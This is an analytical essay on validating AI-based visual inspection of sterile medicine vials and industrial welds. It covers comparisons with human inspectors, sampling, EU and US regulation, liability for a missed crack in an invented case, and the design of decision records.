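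In *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects of Sterile Dosage Forms*, Mahler, Folzer and colleagues (2025) sort defects by their consequences. A crack next to the liquid is critical, a loose particle of non-biological origin in the liquid is usually major, and a fibre on the outside of the container is minor. They multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Each score normally runs from 1 to 5, but any defect that could affect sterility gets 51 for severity. A product of 51 or more counts as critical, so such a defect is critical even if it is very rare and easy to see.

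Manufacturers don't agree on how serious particles are. Mahler and colleagues cite a survey of 13 companies in which 38% classed all particles as critical, 38% classed all of them as major, and 23% used both classes. The choice of class affects the approval of machines, because manufacturers compare machines with human inspectors separately for each class.

When people inspect injectable medicines by eye, they slowly turn each container for about five seconds in front of a white background and another five in front of a black one, according to the guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025). A good target is 30 minutes of inspection followed by a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours in total. Some batches exceed 500,000 vials or syringes, according to The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing sterile drug quality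 with AI-driven inspection*. At ten seconds each, 500,000 vials would take almost 1,400 hours, or a day's work for about 350 inspectors at that limit.

Trainee inspectors first study kits of defective containers. They then work beside an experienced colleague, who reinspects all their units, before taking a test. To pass, they must find every critical defect and a set share of the major ones, while wrongly rejecting no more than a set share of good units, such as 5 to 10%. They requalify at least once a year. The performance of qualified inspectors is also the standard for a machine.

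### What happens on an automated line

A typical machine spins each vial and then stops it. The liquid keeps moving and carries any particles past the cameras, while marks on the glass stay still. Software analyses the images, and the machine ejects the vials that fail. No one normally reviews the images of the vials that pass.

Some machines have a third exit, the grey channel, for vials with an unclear result, often caused by air bubbles. Staff can let these vials stand until the bubbles have gone and then re-inspect them. People also re-inspect vials that were in the machine when it stopped, since it may not have examined them fully. A line with a grey channel is supervisory for the doubtful vials and autonomous for the rest. Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting vials from the reject channel, so good vials rejected by mistake are normally destroyed.

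Before and after each batch, staff run a kit of containers with known defects through the machine. The kit resembles the planted flaws that can be used to test weld analysts, but it may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and empty containers. This test can reveal a failed camera or ejector, but passing it is weaker evidence that the machine still finds hairline cracks.

### Where deep learning replaces fixed rules

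Older inspection software applies rules and thresholds that engineers write. The main difficulty, Jorge Delgado of the drug company Amgen explains in Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), is that glare on glass can look like a crack and a bubble can look like a particle. He cites estimates that such systems reject up to 20% of acceptable units, and sometimes more. At 20%, a batch of 500,000 would lose about 100,000 good vials. Engineers can save some of them by relaxing the thresholds, but the machine then also accepts more defective ones.

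Some vials counted as false rejections do contain particles. *Automated Visual Inspection* points out that machines can detect much smaller particles than people can, and that human inspection remains the reference. When a machine rejects a vial for a particle too small for an inspector to see, the rejection therefore counts as false.

Deep learning helps most with distinctions that are hard to write as rules. Amgen keeps conventional rules for simple checks, such as the colour of the liquid, and adds neural networks to tell glass particles from bubbles and cracks from glare. People have to label the training images, and a defective vial can look perfect from some angles. A labeller who marks every image of that vial as defective trains the network to treat some clean images as defective.

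Amgen and the machine builder Syntegon had already used a network to tell bubbles from particles at the rubber stoppers of syringes. SelectScience's *Syntegon validates first AI-equipped visual inspection system in production line* reports that the network detected 70% more particles and made 60% fewer false detections at one inspection station.

In February 2026, The Medicine Maker described a more recent case at Thermo Fisher Scientific's factory in Monza, Italy. The company reports that combining inspectors with a learned model reduced the false-reject rate for particles by 84% and saved about 60 hours of labour per batch. The article gives no starting rate, so the share of good vials rejected could have fallen, for example, from 10% to 1.6% or from 1% to 0.16%. More importantly, it gives no detection rate, so the reduction could equally have come from a looser rejection threshold or a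 better model. It also doesn't specify which vials people still examine.

The camera maker VITRONIC reports an absolute false-reject rate of 0.2% for a line that started work in April 2022. But VITRONIC had also replaced 1.3-megapixel cameras with 5-megapixel ones, so the model may be only partly responsible for that rate. *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection* (Pathak, 2025) describes a simple fix at AstraZeneca that roughly halved the false rejections of one product. Manufacturers should probably look for such fixes before they train a network.

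### A model trained only on good vials

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) give much more technical detail in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*. They built a model for plastic vials that a machine forms, fills and seals in strips of five. Bonfiglioli Engineering, which makes inspection machines, co-developed the system and funded part of the research.

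Defective vials are rare, so the researchers trained the model only on good ones. They photographed 782 strips repeatedly and cut the pictures into 2.8 million small images. Like the autoencoder in the Strathclyde study, the model flags any image it can't rebuild accurately. On the line, it has to process 60 images of each strip within half a second. The machine rejects the whole strip if the model flags even one image.

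That last rule makes false rejections accumulate. If each of a good strip's 60 images had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the machine would reject 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 5.8% of good strips. If it required at least two flagged images, it would reject only 0.17%, but a defect visible in a single image would pass. The drug company Aspen also requires multiple flagged images when inspecting its glass ampoules. Its line takes up to 14 images of each ampoule, and the software reports a particle only if it appears in a certain number of them, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Deep learning based inspection*. Whoever sets that number decides how many defective ampoules the company will accept to avoid rejecting good ones.

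Ferrari and colleagues tested their model on 141 defective and 120 good products. The machine inspected each product ten times, and a result counted as correct if at least seven of the ten runs gave the right answer. By this measure the model caught 96.8% of the defective products and passed 96.0% of the good ones. (The percentages are slightly odd, because 96.8% of 141 is not a whole number of products, and the paper does not explain this.)

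The rule of seven makes the result harder to apply to production. A defective strip that the machine rejects in exactly seven runs counts as detected, but on the line it passes the cameras once and has about a 30% chance of getting through. The customer also required the machine to do at least as well as its human inspectors on the same products. Ferrari and colleagues do not report the inspectors' scores, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the machine met this requirement, or by what margin.

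### The Knapp comparison

Annex 1 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, which covers sterile medicines, requires automated inspection to be "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods", as quoted in Wilco's *Human-Inspired Automated Visual Inspection*. Manufacturers usually show this with a test named after Julius Knapp. In 1980, he and a colleague published a validation procedure based on human performance, which Knapp and Abramson (1990) extended to more types of machine.

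The test starts with human inspectors, because nobody can tell how visible a particle is without having people look for it. In an example from A3P (2023), an industry association, five inspectors each examined a kit of containers ten times, giving 50 results per container. A container that they rejected 45 times has a detection probability of 90%.

Containers with a probability of at least 70% form the reject zone, those below 30% form the acceptance zone, and those in between are grey. The comparison uses only the reject zone. Its efficiency is the average detection probability of the *n* containers in it:

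reject zone efficiency = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The machine then inspects the same kit at least ten times. It passes if its average for those containers is at least as high as the inspectors' average. Suppose the reject zone contains three vials:

| Vial | Inspectors reject it | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of the time | 100% of the time |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 60% |
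| Average | 80% | 83% |

The machine passes the test, although it misses vial C more often than the inspectors do. The average gives the three vials equal weight, but the factory may not produce the three kinds of defect equally often. If 80 of the next 100 defective vials resemble C, and ten each resemble A and B, the inspectors would miss 27 and the machine would miss 33, so the machine would be the worse choice for this factory.

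The average also ignores how serious each defect is. If C has a crack and the others contain particles, the machine is better than people at finding particles, a major defect, but worse at finding cracks, a critical one. Posset and colleagues call for a comparison within each defect class, which would reveal this because the machine would score 60% for cracks against 70% for people. But they don't require a comparison for individual containers. If all three vials contain particles and the company puts all particles in one class, the comparison won't show that the machine does worse than people on C.

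Requiring the machine to match people on every vial would be too strict, because an acceptable machine could fail by chance. If its true detection rate for a vial were 70%, the same as the inspectors' rate, it would still detect the defect in six or fewer of ten runs about 35% of the time. In a kit with dozens of defective vials, it would almost certainly fall short on some. A reasonable compromise would be to group similar defects, such as glass splinters near the stopper, and compare the machine with people on each group. If the machine scores much worse on one group, engineers can run those vials more often to find out whether the difference is real.

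Grey vials cause a different problem because they don't count towards the result. If inspectors find a particle 65% of the time, a machine could miss it on every run and still pass. Chance also affects which vials are grey. With 50 inspections, a vial with a true detection probability of 70% has a 43% chance of scoring below 70% and being classed as grey.

Human performance is one possible standard for the machine, and fixed criteria are another. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* considers fixed criteria reasonable if the company already applies them to its inspectors. If a rule required the machine to always detect certain cracks, better results on particles would not make up for missing them.

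### Sampling the accepted vials

After the machine inspects the batch, people examine a random sample of the vials it accepted. An acceptable quality limit (AQL) determines how many defects of each class the sample may contain. Posset and colleagues describe typical limits of 0.65 for major defects and 4.0 for minor ones, with no critical defects allowed in the sample. If the sample fails, the whole accepted batch needs another inspection and another sample, and the company may tighten the limits for that second sample.

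Sampling adds a second inspection with different weaknesses. In the example, human inspectors reject vials like C more often than the machine does, and they may inspect the sample without time limits. According to *New Q&A Document on the Visual Inspection of Parenterals available*, production staff who do the sampling after a manual inspection should come from a different team. On an automated line, a machine does the first inspection and a person inspects the sample, so the second inspector is different in any case.

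A sample from one batch is still small, so it can reveal a serious breakdown but probably not an occasional missed crack. Suppose the machine accepts 500,000 vials, including 50 with cracks, and inspectors examine 800. Even if they never overlook a crack, their chance of finding at least one is only 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸⁰⁰ = 7.7%. For a 95% chance, the accepted vials would have to include almost 1,900 cracked ones.

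Sampling works better over many batches. If the same machine lets through 50 cracked vials in each of 100 batches, the samples will contain about eight of them in total. Posset and colleagues recommend tracking the sampling results over time and suggest that this can serve as continuous revalidation of the machine. However, the company may already have shipped dozens of batches by the time the pattern becomes clear.

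If a sample fails, running the batch through the same machine again may catch a particle that had drifted behind the label, but probably won't catch a kind of crack that the machine can't recognise. Posset and colleagues leave the choice of reinspection method to an authorised, qualified person.

### Releasing the batch

Accepting a vial and releasing a batch are separate decisions. In the European Union, a named individual, the Qualified Person, certifies each batch before sale. In the United States, the company's quality unit has this authority and must ensure that someone reviews the batch records before release. Neither normally sees the vials, so both rely on the sampling result, the number and type of rejected vials, and the other production and laboratory records.

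The reject count matters because a higher count suggests that more defective vials have also passed inspection. Suppose a machine catches 90% of defects. If 0.1% of 500,000 vials are defective, 50 defective vials pass. If a fault on the filling line raises the share to 2%, 1,000 pass, even though the machine still catches 90%. An image of a single vial cannot reveal this increase. Companies therefore set limits for each kind of defect and investigate any batch that exceeds them. For defects that threaten sterility, Posset and colleagues set the limit at zero.

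False rejections can hide such a rise. With a 10% false-reject rate, the fault in this example would raise the total share of rejected vials from 10.1% to 11.6%, which might look like ordinary variation. With a 0.2% rate, it would raise the share from 0.3% to 2.0%. Fewer false rejections make the fault easier for the Qualified Person to notice and waste less good medicine.

A person also has to interpret the machine's report, which can sort rejects by technical type, such as defects in the side wall, but not by whether they are critical, major or minor. A side-wall defect could be a harmless scratch or a crack, and the trend does not mean much for patients until someone determines which.

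### The EU's draft rules for AI

The European Commission and PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on artificial intelligence in July 2025. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and regulators had not adopted the text by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The software vendor SciLife reports that the European Medicines Agency aims to send the Commission a final version in the last quarter of 2026. Until the annex takes effect, companies must follow the general rules for computerised systems and validation.

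PIC/S's *Annex 22* would apply to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would permit only frozen models that always give the same output for the same input, and exclude generative AI and large language models from these uses. A typical vial-inspection network meets these conditions. The same vial can still pass on one run and fail on the next, because a particle inside it has moved and the cameras have taken different pictures.

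Under the draft, developers must never have had access to the test data, and the company must log every access and record how often it has used the data for testing. Vials used for the final test must not have appeared in training, unless their features are independent. Otherwise a network could score well just by recognising a vial from training, as with the copied cracks in weld data. If a company is too small to separate its staff completely, someone who has seen the test data may work on training, but only together with a colleague who has not.

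The PIC/S draft also discourages using generative AI to produce test data. Delgado recommends using AI-generated images to expand training sets, which the draft doesn't forbid. A manufacturer could train on generated images of cracks, but would have to justify testing on them.

A model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. An expert in the process defines the criteria, and the company approves them before testing starts. If the model replaces an old machine instead of people, that machine's performance might be a low standard, but Annex 1's comparison with manual inspection would still apply.

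The draft could also partly correct the weakness in the Knapp average. It calls for test data to be divided into subgroups where applicable, for instance by the type and severity of defects, with enough data in each for adequate statistical confidence. But PIC/S lets the criteria differ between subgroups and does not explicitly require the model to perform as well as people in every one. The expert who sets the criteria would have to decide whether a machine may do worse than people on vial C.

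The draft would have companies consider setting the model to report "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The grey channel is well suited to these vials. If 1% of a 500,000-vial batch went there, people would have to examine 5,000 vials, which would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. A confidence threshold can't catch every mistake, because a network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a defect is unlike anything in its training data. PIC/S gives no figure for the threshold.

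The rules on human review apply when a company has tested a model less thoroughly because the model only advises a person, who makes the decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for manual work, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. ENIQ, by contrast, requires qualification even for a model that only gives a second opinion. The PIC/S approach relies on operators to catch what the testing missed. This could be optimistic, given that Bertović's trainees accepted over half of the planted errors. Monitoring would address the problem only if it included cases in which the model was wrong.

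Once a model is in use, the manufacturer must watch for changes in its performance and in the images it receives. A fading lamp could affect both. A change of glass supplier would require an evaluation, and the manufacturer would have to justify any decision not to retest the model. If a supplier trained the model, the manufacturer must still review the documentation.

### The Purolea letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed the review of AI output in a very different setting. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the agency objected to a small manufacturer's use of AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. It said the company must review such documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and had broken those rules by not doing so.

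If the company resumes production and uses AI to help with these activities, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter concerns agents that draft documents and does not mention inspection machines, so it does not appear to require a person to check every vial that a machine accepts. A specification or procedure can affect every batch made under it, and a person can read it before anyone uses it. Having a person check each of half a million vials would mean returning to manual inspection.

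## Who answers for a missed defect, and what the record must show

When a missed defect injures someone, investigators work backwards to the people who read the data, approved the procedure and signed off. How far back they have to go depends on how much of the reading a machine did.

### The crack at position 412

In this invented case, an inspection company scans steam pipes at a heating plant in an EU country in March 2027. As in the earlier weld example, the scan covers 1,000 positions, of which 20 contain cracks. A newly released model gives each position a score from 0 to 100 and flags every score of 30 or more. It flags 116 positions, including 18 of the 20 with cracks. Position 412 contains a crack but scores 27, and the final report lists no indication there. Three years later the weld at that position bursts, and steam burns a visiting electrician.

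The inspection company proposed the threshold of 30. An engineer at the plant approved both the threshold and the model after a trial in which the model found 29 flaws out of 29. This is true in all three arrangements, but other facts differ:

| | Advisory | Supervisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector could see | The echo at 412, without a mark | The 116 flagged positions, and 412 only if she chose to open it | Nothing during the inspection |
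| What the threshold determined | Whether 412 carried a mark | Whether anyone had to look at 412 | Whether the weld passed |
| Who monitored the model | The inspector, by comparing it with her own reading | The inspection company, from false calls and samples of unflagged positions | The plant, from planted flaws and repeat inspections |
| Who signed, and for what | The inspector, for all 1,000 positions | The inspector, for 116 positions, and the engineer, for relying on the model elsewhere | The engineer, for the approved process |

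In the advisory arrangement, the inspector may have scrolled past the echo, judged it harmless, or thought it was a crack and changed her mind when she saw that the model had not flagged it. The final report would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Retraining might help an inspector who overlooked the echo, but if she withdrew a correct finding, the plant should also look at how the software presents its results.

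In the supervisory arrangement, she did nothing wrong unless the procedure told her to check unflagged positions and she skipped them. Investigators would focus on the threshold. A threshold of 20 would have flagged position 412, along with 196 sound positions. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would have taken about six and a half hours. The engineer did not know that a crack lay in that range, but he could have used the trial to find out how much work a lower threshold would create.

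A threshold of 30 is easier to defend in the autonomous arrangement, where each extra false call could lead to a needless repair. But the plant could have sent positions scoring between 20 and 30 to a person, much as medicine manufacturers send doubtful vials to a grey channel, and the engineer would have to explain why it did not.

### Claims and defences

The electrician may have claims against several parties:

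| Defendant | Likely claim | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | She carelessly missed or dismissed the crack | The procedure did not require her to look at 412, or she made a reasonable judgement |
| Inspection company | It read the scan badly or proposed an unsafe threshold | It followed the approved procedure and told the plant how many cracks the model might miss |
| Plant operator | It ran an unsafe pipe and relied on a poor inspection | It used a tested method and had no warning of the crack |
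| Model supplier | The model was defective, or its instructions left out a known weakness | The model performed as promised, and the supplier never promised that it would find every crack |

An employed inspector is unlikely to pay the compensation herself. In Sweden, for example, employers normally pay for damage that employees negligently cause at work, and employees are liable only in exceptional circumstances. She could still lose her job or her certification, so she needs to be able to show what she saw.

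The inspection company and the plant are likely to blame each other. The company can point to the engineer's approval, and the plant can reply that it hired the company for its expertise. Their contract may settle how they share the cost, but it generally can't take away the electrician's claims.

The supplier's defence is strong if the model's misses look random. A model that finds 90% of cracks will miss some, and one miss does not show that its supplier exaggerated. The defence is much weaker if the model missed both cracks because they ran across the weld and the supplier already knew that the model was poor at detecting such cracks. A plant may see only one such failure in ten years, but a supplier with many customers could notice the pattern if those customers report their misses.

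All four defendants can also argue that finding the crack would have changed nothing. If it was still within the acceptance limits in 2027, the plant might have left the weld in service anyway. To test this, experts need the original scan so they can estimate the crack's size at the time.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Claims for negligence depend on national law, and the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The electrician would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the supplier was careless. The 1985 directive still governs models already on the market by that date, and its application to software is less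 clear.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the new directive, so the electrician could claim for burns, but the plant would have to rely on its contract or national law to recover the cost of the pipe. The directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents if international conventions cover it. Under the Paris Convention, which many European countries have joined, only the operator of the nuclear plant is liable to victims, even if it was not at fault. A model supplier is therefore much better protected from victims' claims if the missed crack releases radiation than if it only causes a steam burn.

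Whether the model was defective depends mainly on the safety people are entitled to expect from it. The supplier's instructions, its advertising and the model's intended use all matter. An earlier version is not defective merely because a later version finds the crack. A supplier that analyses the scans itself and sends the plant only a report may argue that it sold a service, which the directive does not cover as such.

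The supplier cannot reduce the electrician's compensation by proving that the inspector also made a mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from her employer. A human check therefore does not protect the supplier from the victim's claim. The directive also gives the supplier a reason to keep good records, because if the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the model was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise.

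Under the directive, injured people have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the symptoms of the injury appear slowly. There is no similar extension for cracks that grow slowly. Ten years is enough for the electrician, but the crack at Palisades grew for 12 years before the plant found a leak.

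### Which inspection models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Breaching them can also help a claimant, because a court must presume a product defective if it does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

The act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems to record events automatically and to allow human oversight, which includes helping the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, follow the supplier's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

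The act calls the supplier in the example the provider and the inspection company the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the inspection company had commissioned the model and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

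The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another delay, because these dates do not depend on technical standards being ready. Only one of the standards, on suppliers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

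An inspection model is most likely to be high-risk if it is a safety component. It counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. A model that looks for scratched paint would be excluded, but one that looks for dangerous cracks would not.

Under Annex I, the safety component must belong to a product that needs third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the detection of worn safety-related parts as a possible safety function and count false negatives as malfunctions. But the system must be part of the product, or intended to be. A crack monitor supplied as part of a boiler could meet this condition, but a model that looks for the same cracks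 on an inspection company's computer probably would not.

Annex III covers safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but the draft guidance for these uses is hard to apply to inspection. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that one recognised safety function is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. Yet the European Commission lists a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines and a patrolling robot in a heating plant as examples of systems that are not high-risk. It reasons that the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of the tool, and that the robot can only detect problems, not act on them.

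Few inspection models would be high-risk under Annex III if detection alone could never be a safety function. The reasoning about independent safeguards seems more useful. An advisory model adds a safeguard, whereas a screening model replaces the inspector's reading of unflagged positions. If the screening model fails, a dangerous crack can stay in service. How a plant uses a model could therefore affect whether it is high-risk.

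The plant must also be officially designated as a critical entity, so the same model could be high-risk at one heating plant and not at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not yet final, and they state that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

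Applied to the main kinds of inspection, the amended act and the draft guidelines suggest the following:

| Inspection model | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Crack monitor built into a boiler | High-risk from 2 August 2028 if the boiler needs third-party assessment |
| Model that screens pipe scans at a heating or power plant | Uncertain, but the duties would start on 2 December 2027 |
| Model built into an aircraft or a train | Aviation or railway law would set most of the requirements if it is a safety component |
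| Vial inspection on a medicines line | Probably not high-risk, because Annex I does not list medicines and the model does not protect people from the machine; the draft Annex 22 would apply instead |

A system already in use before the relevant date becomes subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The model in the example could therefore stay exempt for years. This gives a supplier a reason not to retrain a frozen model, even one with a known weakness. The Product Liability Directive creates the opposite incentive, because a supplier that controls a model's updates can be liable for failing to provide one needed for safety.

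Companies whose systems are not high-risk must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### What happened to machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machine manufacturers should then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. This matters more for a robot that carries an ultrasonic probe and uses AI to avoid hitting people than for a model that only reads the robot's scans.

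The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change, arguing in Social Europe that manufacturers now have no equivalent legal duties for AI in machinery and that technical standards cannot replace such duties. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk products will not apply before August 2028 anyway, so the gap in time is smaller than this suggests. A real gap would open only if the European Commission missed the deadline or wrote weaker requirements. The confederation's concern about the content of the requirements is therefore more persuasive than its concern about the delay.

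### Delegating the work and keeping the duty

Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets quality-assurance requirements for American nuclear plants. A plant's owner may delegate any part of its quality-assurance programme to contractors but remains responsible for the programme. The owner must also check how well its contractors control quality and ensure that qualified people carry out nondestructive testing with qualified procedures.

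If position 412 were in an American reactor, the owner could hire an inspection company, which could buy a model from someone else. The owner could sue either of them under its contracts. But the NRC would ask how the owner had checked the contractor and the procedure, so the owner could not answer an NRC finding by saying that the model had made the decision.

Under workplace safety law, an American employer cannot hand its safety duties to a vendor or an algorithm, according to an article in the National Law Review. The article recommends deciding in advance who reviews each alert and how quickly, and keeping records of the responses.

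### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Knowing who must pay or answer to a regulator does not settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it. A learning machine follows rules that its makers did not write and can't fully predict, so according to Matthias, neither its manufacturer nor its user has enough control to be responsible for what it does. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that they leave a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

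Freezing the model weakens this argument only a little, because nobody could have predicted that position 412 would score 27. But the plant's engineer knew that a trial on 29 flaws could not rule out a miss rate of up to about 10%. People can be responsible for accepting a risk even if they can't predict where the harm will occur. If a plant skipped every tenth weld, it would be responsible for the cracks it missed there, even though it couldn't have known in advance where they were. Matthias's argument is stronger when a model misses a new type of flaw that nobody had reason to test for.

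Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators thought a light meant that a valve was closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

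An inspector who screens flags but signs for the whole weld is in a similar situation. So is an inspector in an advisory arrangement if her schedule leaves her only a few seconds for each position.

These two ideas are compatible. If no one clearly deserves the blame, a company may find it convenient to choose whoever signed last.

Other philosophers reply that organisations can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose the practices around a technology. In inspection, a senior engineer could sign a statement accepting responsibility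 for cracks the model fails to flag.

Signing such a statement doesn't give the engineer any control. A company could ask a junior employee to sign it and so have someone to blame if a defect is missed. The person who signs therefore needs the authority to lower the threshold, refuse the model or stop using it, and the time and information to use that authority well.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also allocate responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not cover inspection models, but a plant could divide responsibility the same way. The engineer who approves the threshold would own the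 risk, and another team would monitor the model's performance. An independent auditor would check both, and the board would oversee the arrangement.

Assigning responsibility in advance works well for deciding who must explain a failure and put it right. It works less well for blame, which also depends on what each person knew and could have done at the time. A plant can't establish those facts beforehand, but it can keep the evidence needed to establish them after a failure.

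### A decision record for position 412

The European Trade Union Confederation imagines a forklift whose automatic brake fails to respond to a pedestrian, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. An inspection report can leave investigators with the same problem. Appendix B requires inspection records to identify at least the inspector, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiencies. An entry such as "ultrasonic scan, no indications, acceptable", with the inspector's name, could meet this minimum without showing whether the inspector ever saw the echo from the missed defect.

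A decision record should let investigators reconstruct what happened at each position. The following example uses the advisory arrangement and assumes that the inspector files her own finding before she sees the model's:

| Field | Entry for position 412 | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scan data | Original file kept; coverage and signal checks passed | Did the scan capture the crack, and how large was it? |
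| Model version | Version 3.2, frozen 14 January 2027, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Did the company use the approved model? |
| Threshold and approval | 30; proposed by the inspection company, approved by plant engineer L. Berg after a trial with 29 detections out of 29 | Who accepted the risk of a miss, and on what evidence? |
| Model's result | Score 27, no flag | Did the model miss the crack, or did a person dismiss its flag? |
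| Inspector's first call | 09:42: possible crack, 11 mm long | Could a person recognise the crack without help? |
| Display | 09:44: "no flag" shown, score hidden | What did the inspector know when she made her final call? |
| Inspector's second call | 09:45: harmless echo from the weld edge | Did she change her mind after seeing the model's result? |
| Changes and overrides, with reasons | First call withdrawn: "close to weld edge, model found nothing" | Did she have new evidence, or did she rely on the model? |
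| Disposition | Weld kept in service, no further examination; decided by L. Berg | Who decided to use the pipe, and did he know about the first call? |
| Signatures | M. Lind, for reading all 1,000 positions; L. Berg, for the disposition | What did each person accept responsibility for? |

Because the record includes the inspector's first call, investigators can see that she found the crack and withdrew her finding three minutes later. If that call were missing, she would seem to have overlooked the crack. Investigators would then ask why the procedure let her withdraw the finding without another examination, and whether the engineer knew she had withdrawn it.

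The display field matters because the same result can mean different things depending on how the software presents it. Suppose the inspector first thought there was an even chance that the echo came from a crack. The model leaves 10% of cracks and 90% of sound positions unflagged, so after she sees "no flag", the chance of a crack is:

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 10%

If the screen had shown that the score was between 20 and 30, the figure would have been higher. One crack in 20 falls in that range (5%), as do 196 of the 980 sound positions (20%):

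0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 20%

By hiding the score, the software made a crack seem half as likely. Even a 10% chance would justify another pass with the probe. (The calculation treats the inspector's judgement and the model's score as independent evidence. They come from the same echo, so the model's result should probably have changed her mind less than this.)

In a supervisory arrangement, the display field would read "not opened", and both of the inspector's calls would be blank. This record would protect her from being accused of ignoring the echo. In an autonomous arrangement, the approval and monitoring records would matter most. They should include any failed trials, supplier warnings and requests to change the threshold.

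A log can show that position 412 was open for 70 seconds, but not that the inspector was paying attention. People may also write reasons mainly to protect themselves. The software should therefore add the times automatically and keep earlier entries when someone corrects them. The plant should keep its own copy, because otherwise it would depend on the supplier or the inspection company for evidence that could be used against them.

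The AI Act's minimum of six months is far too short for inspection logs. The electrician's accident happened after three years, and other cracks take much longer to cause a failure. A sensible rule would be to keep the record while the part is in service, and then until the time limit for legal claims has passed. The plant would also need to keep the frozen model and the software that runs it, so experts could repeat the analysis and check that position 412 scored 27.

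Software can fill in much of this record, but written reasons take the inspector time. At 30 seconds each, explaining the model's 98 false calls would take her 49 minutes. Justifying her decision at all 1,000 positions would take more than eight hours, and she would probably start pasting in the same sentence. A better rule is to require reasons only when she rejects a flag, adds a finding that the model missed or changes her first call.
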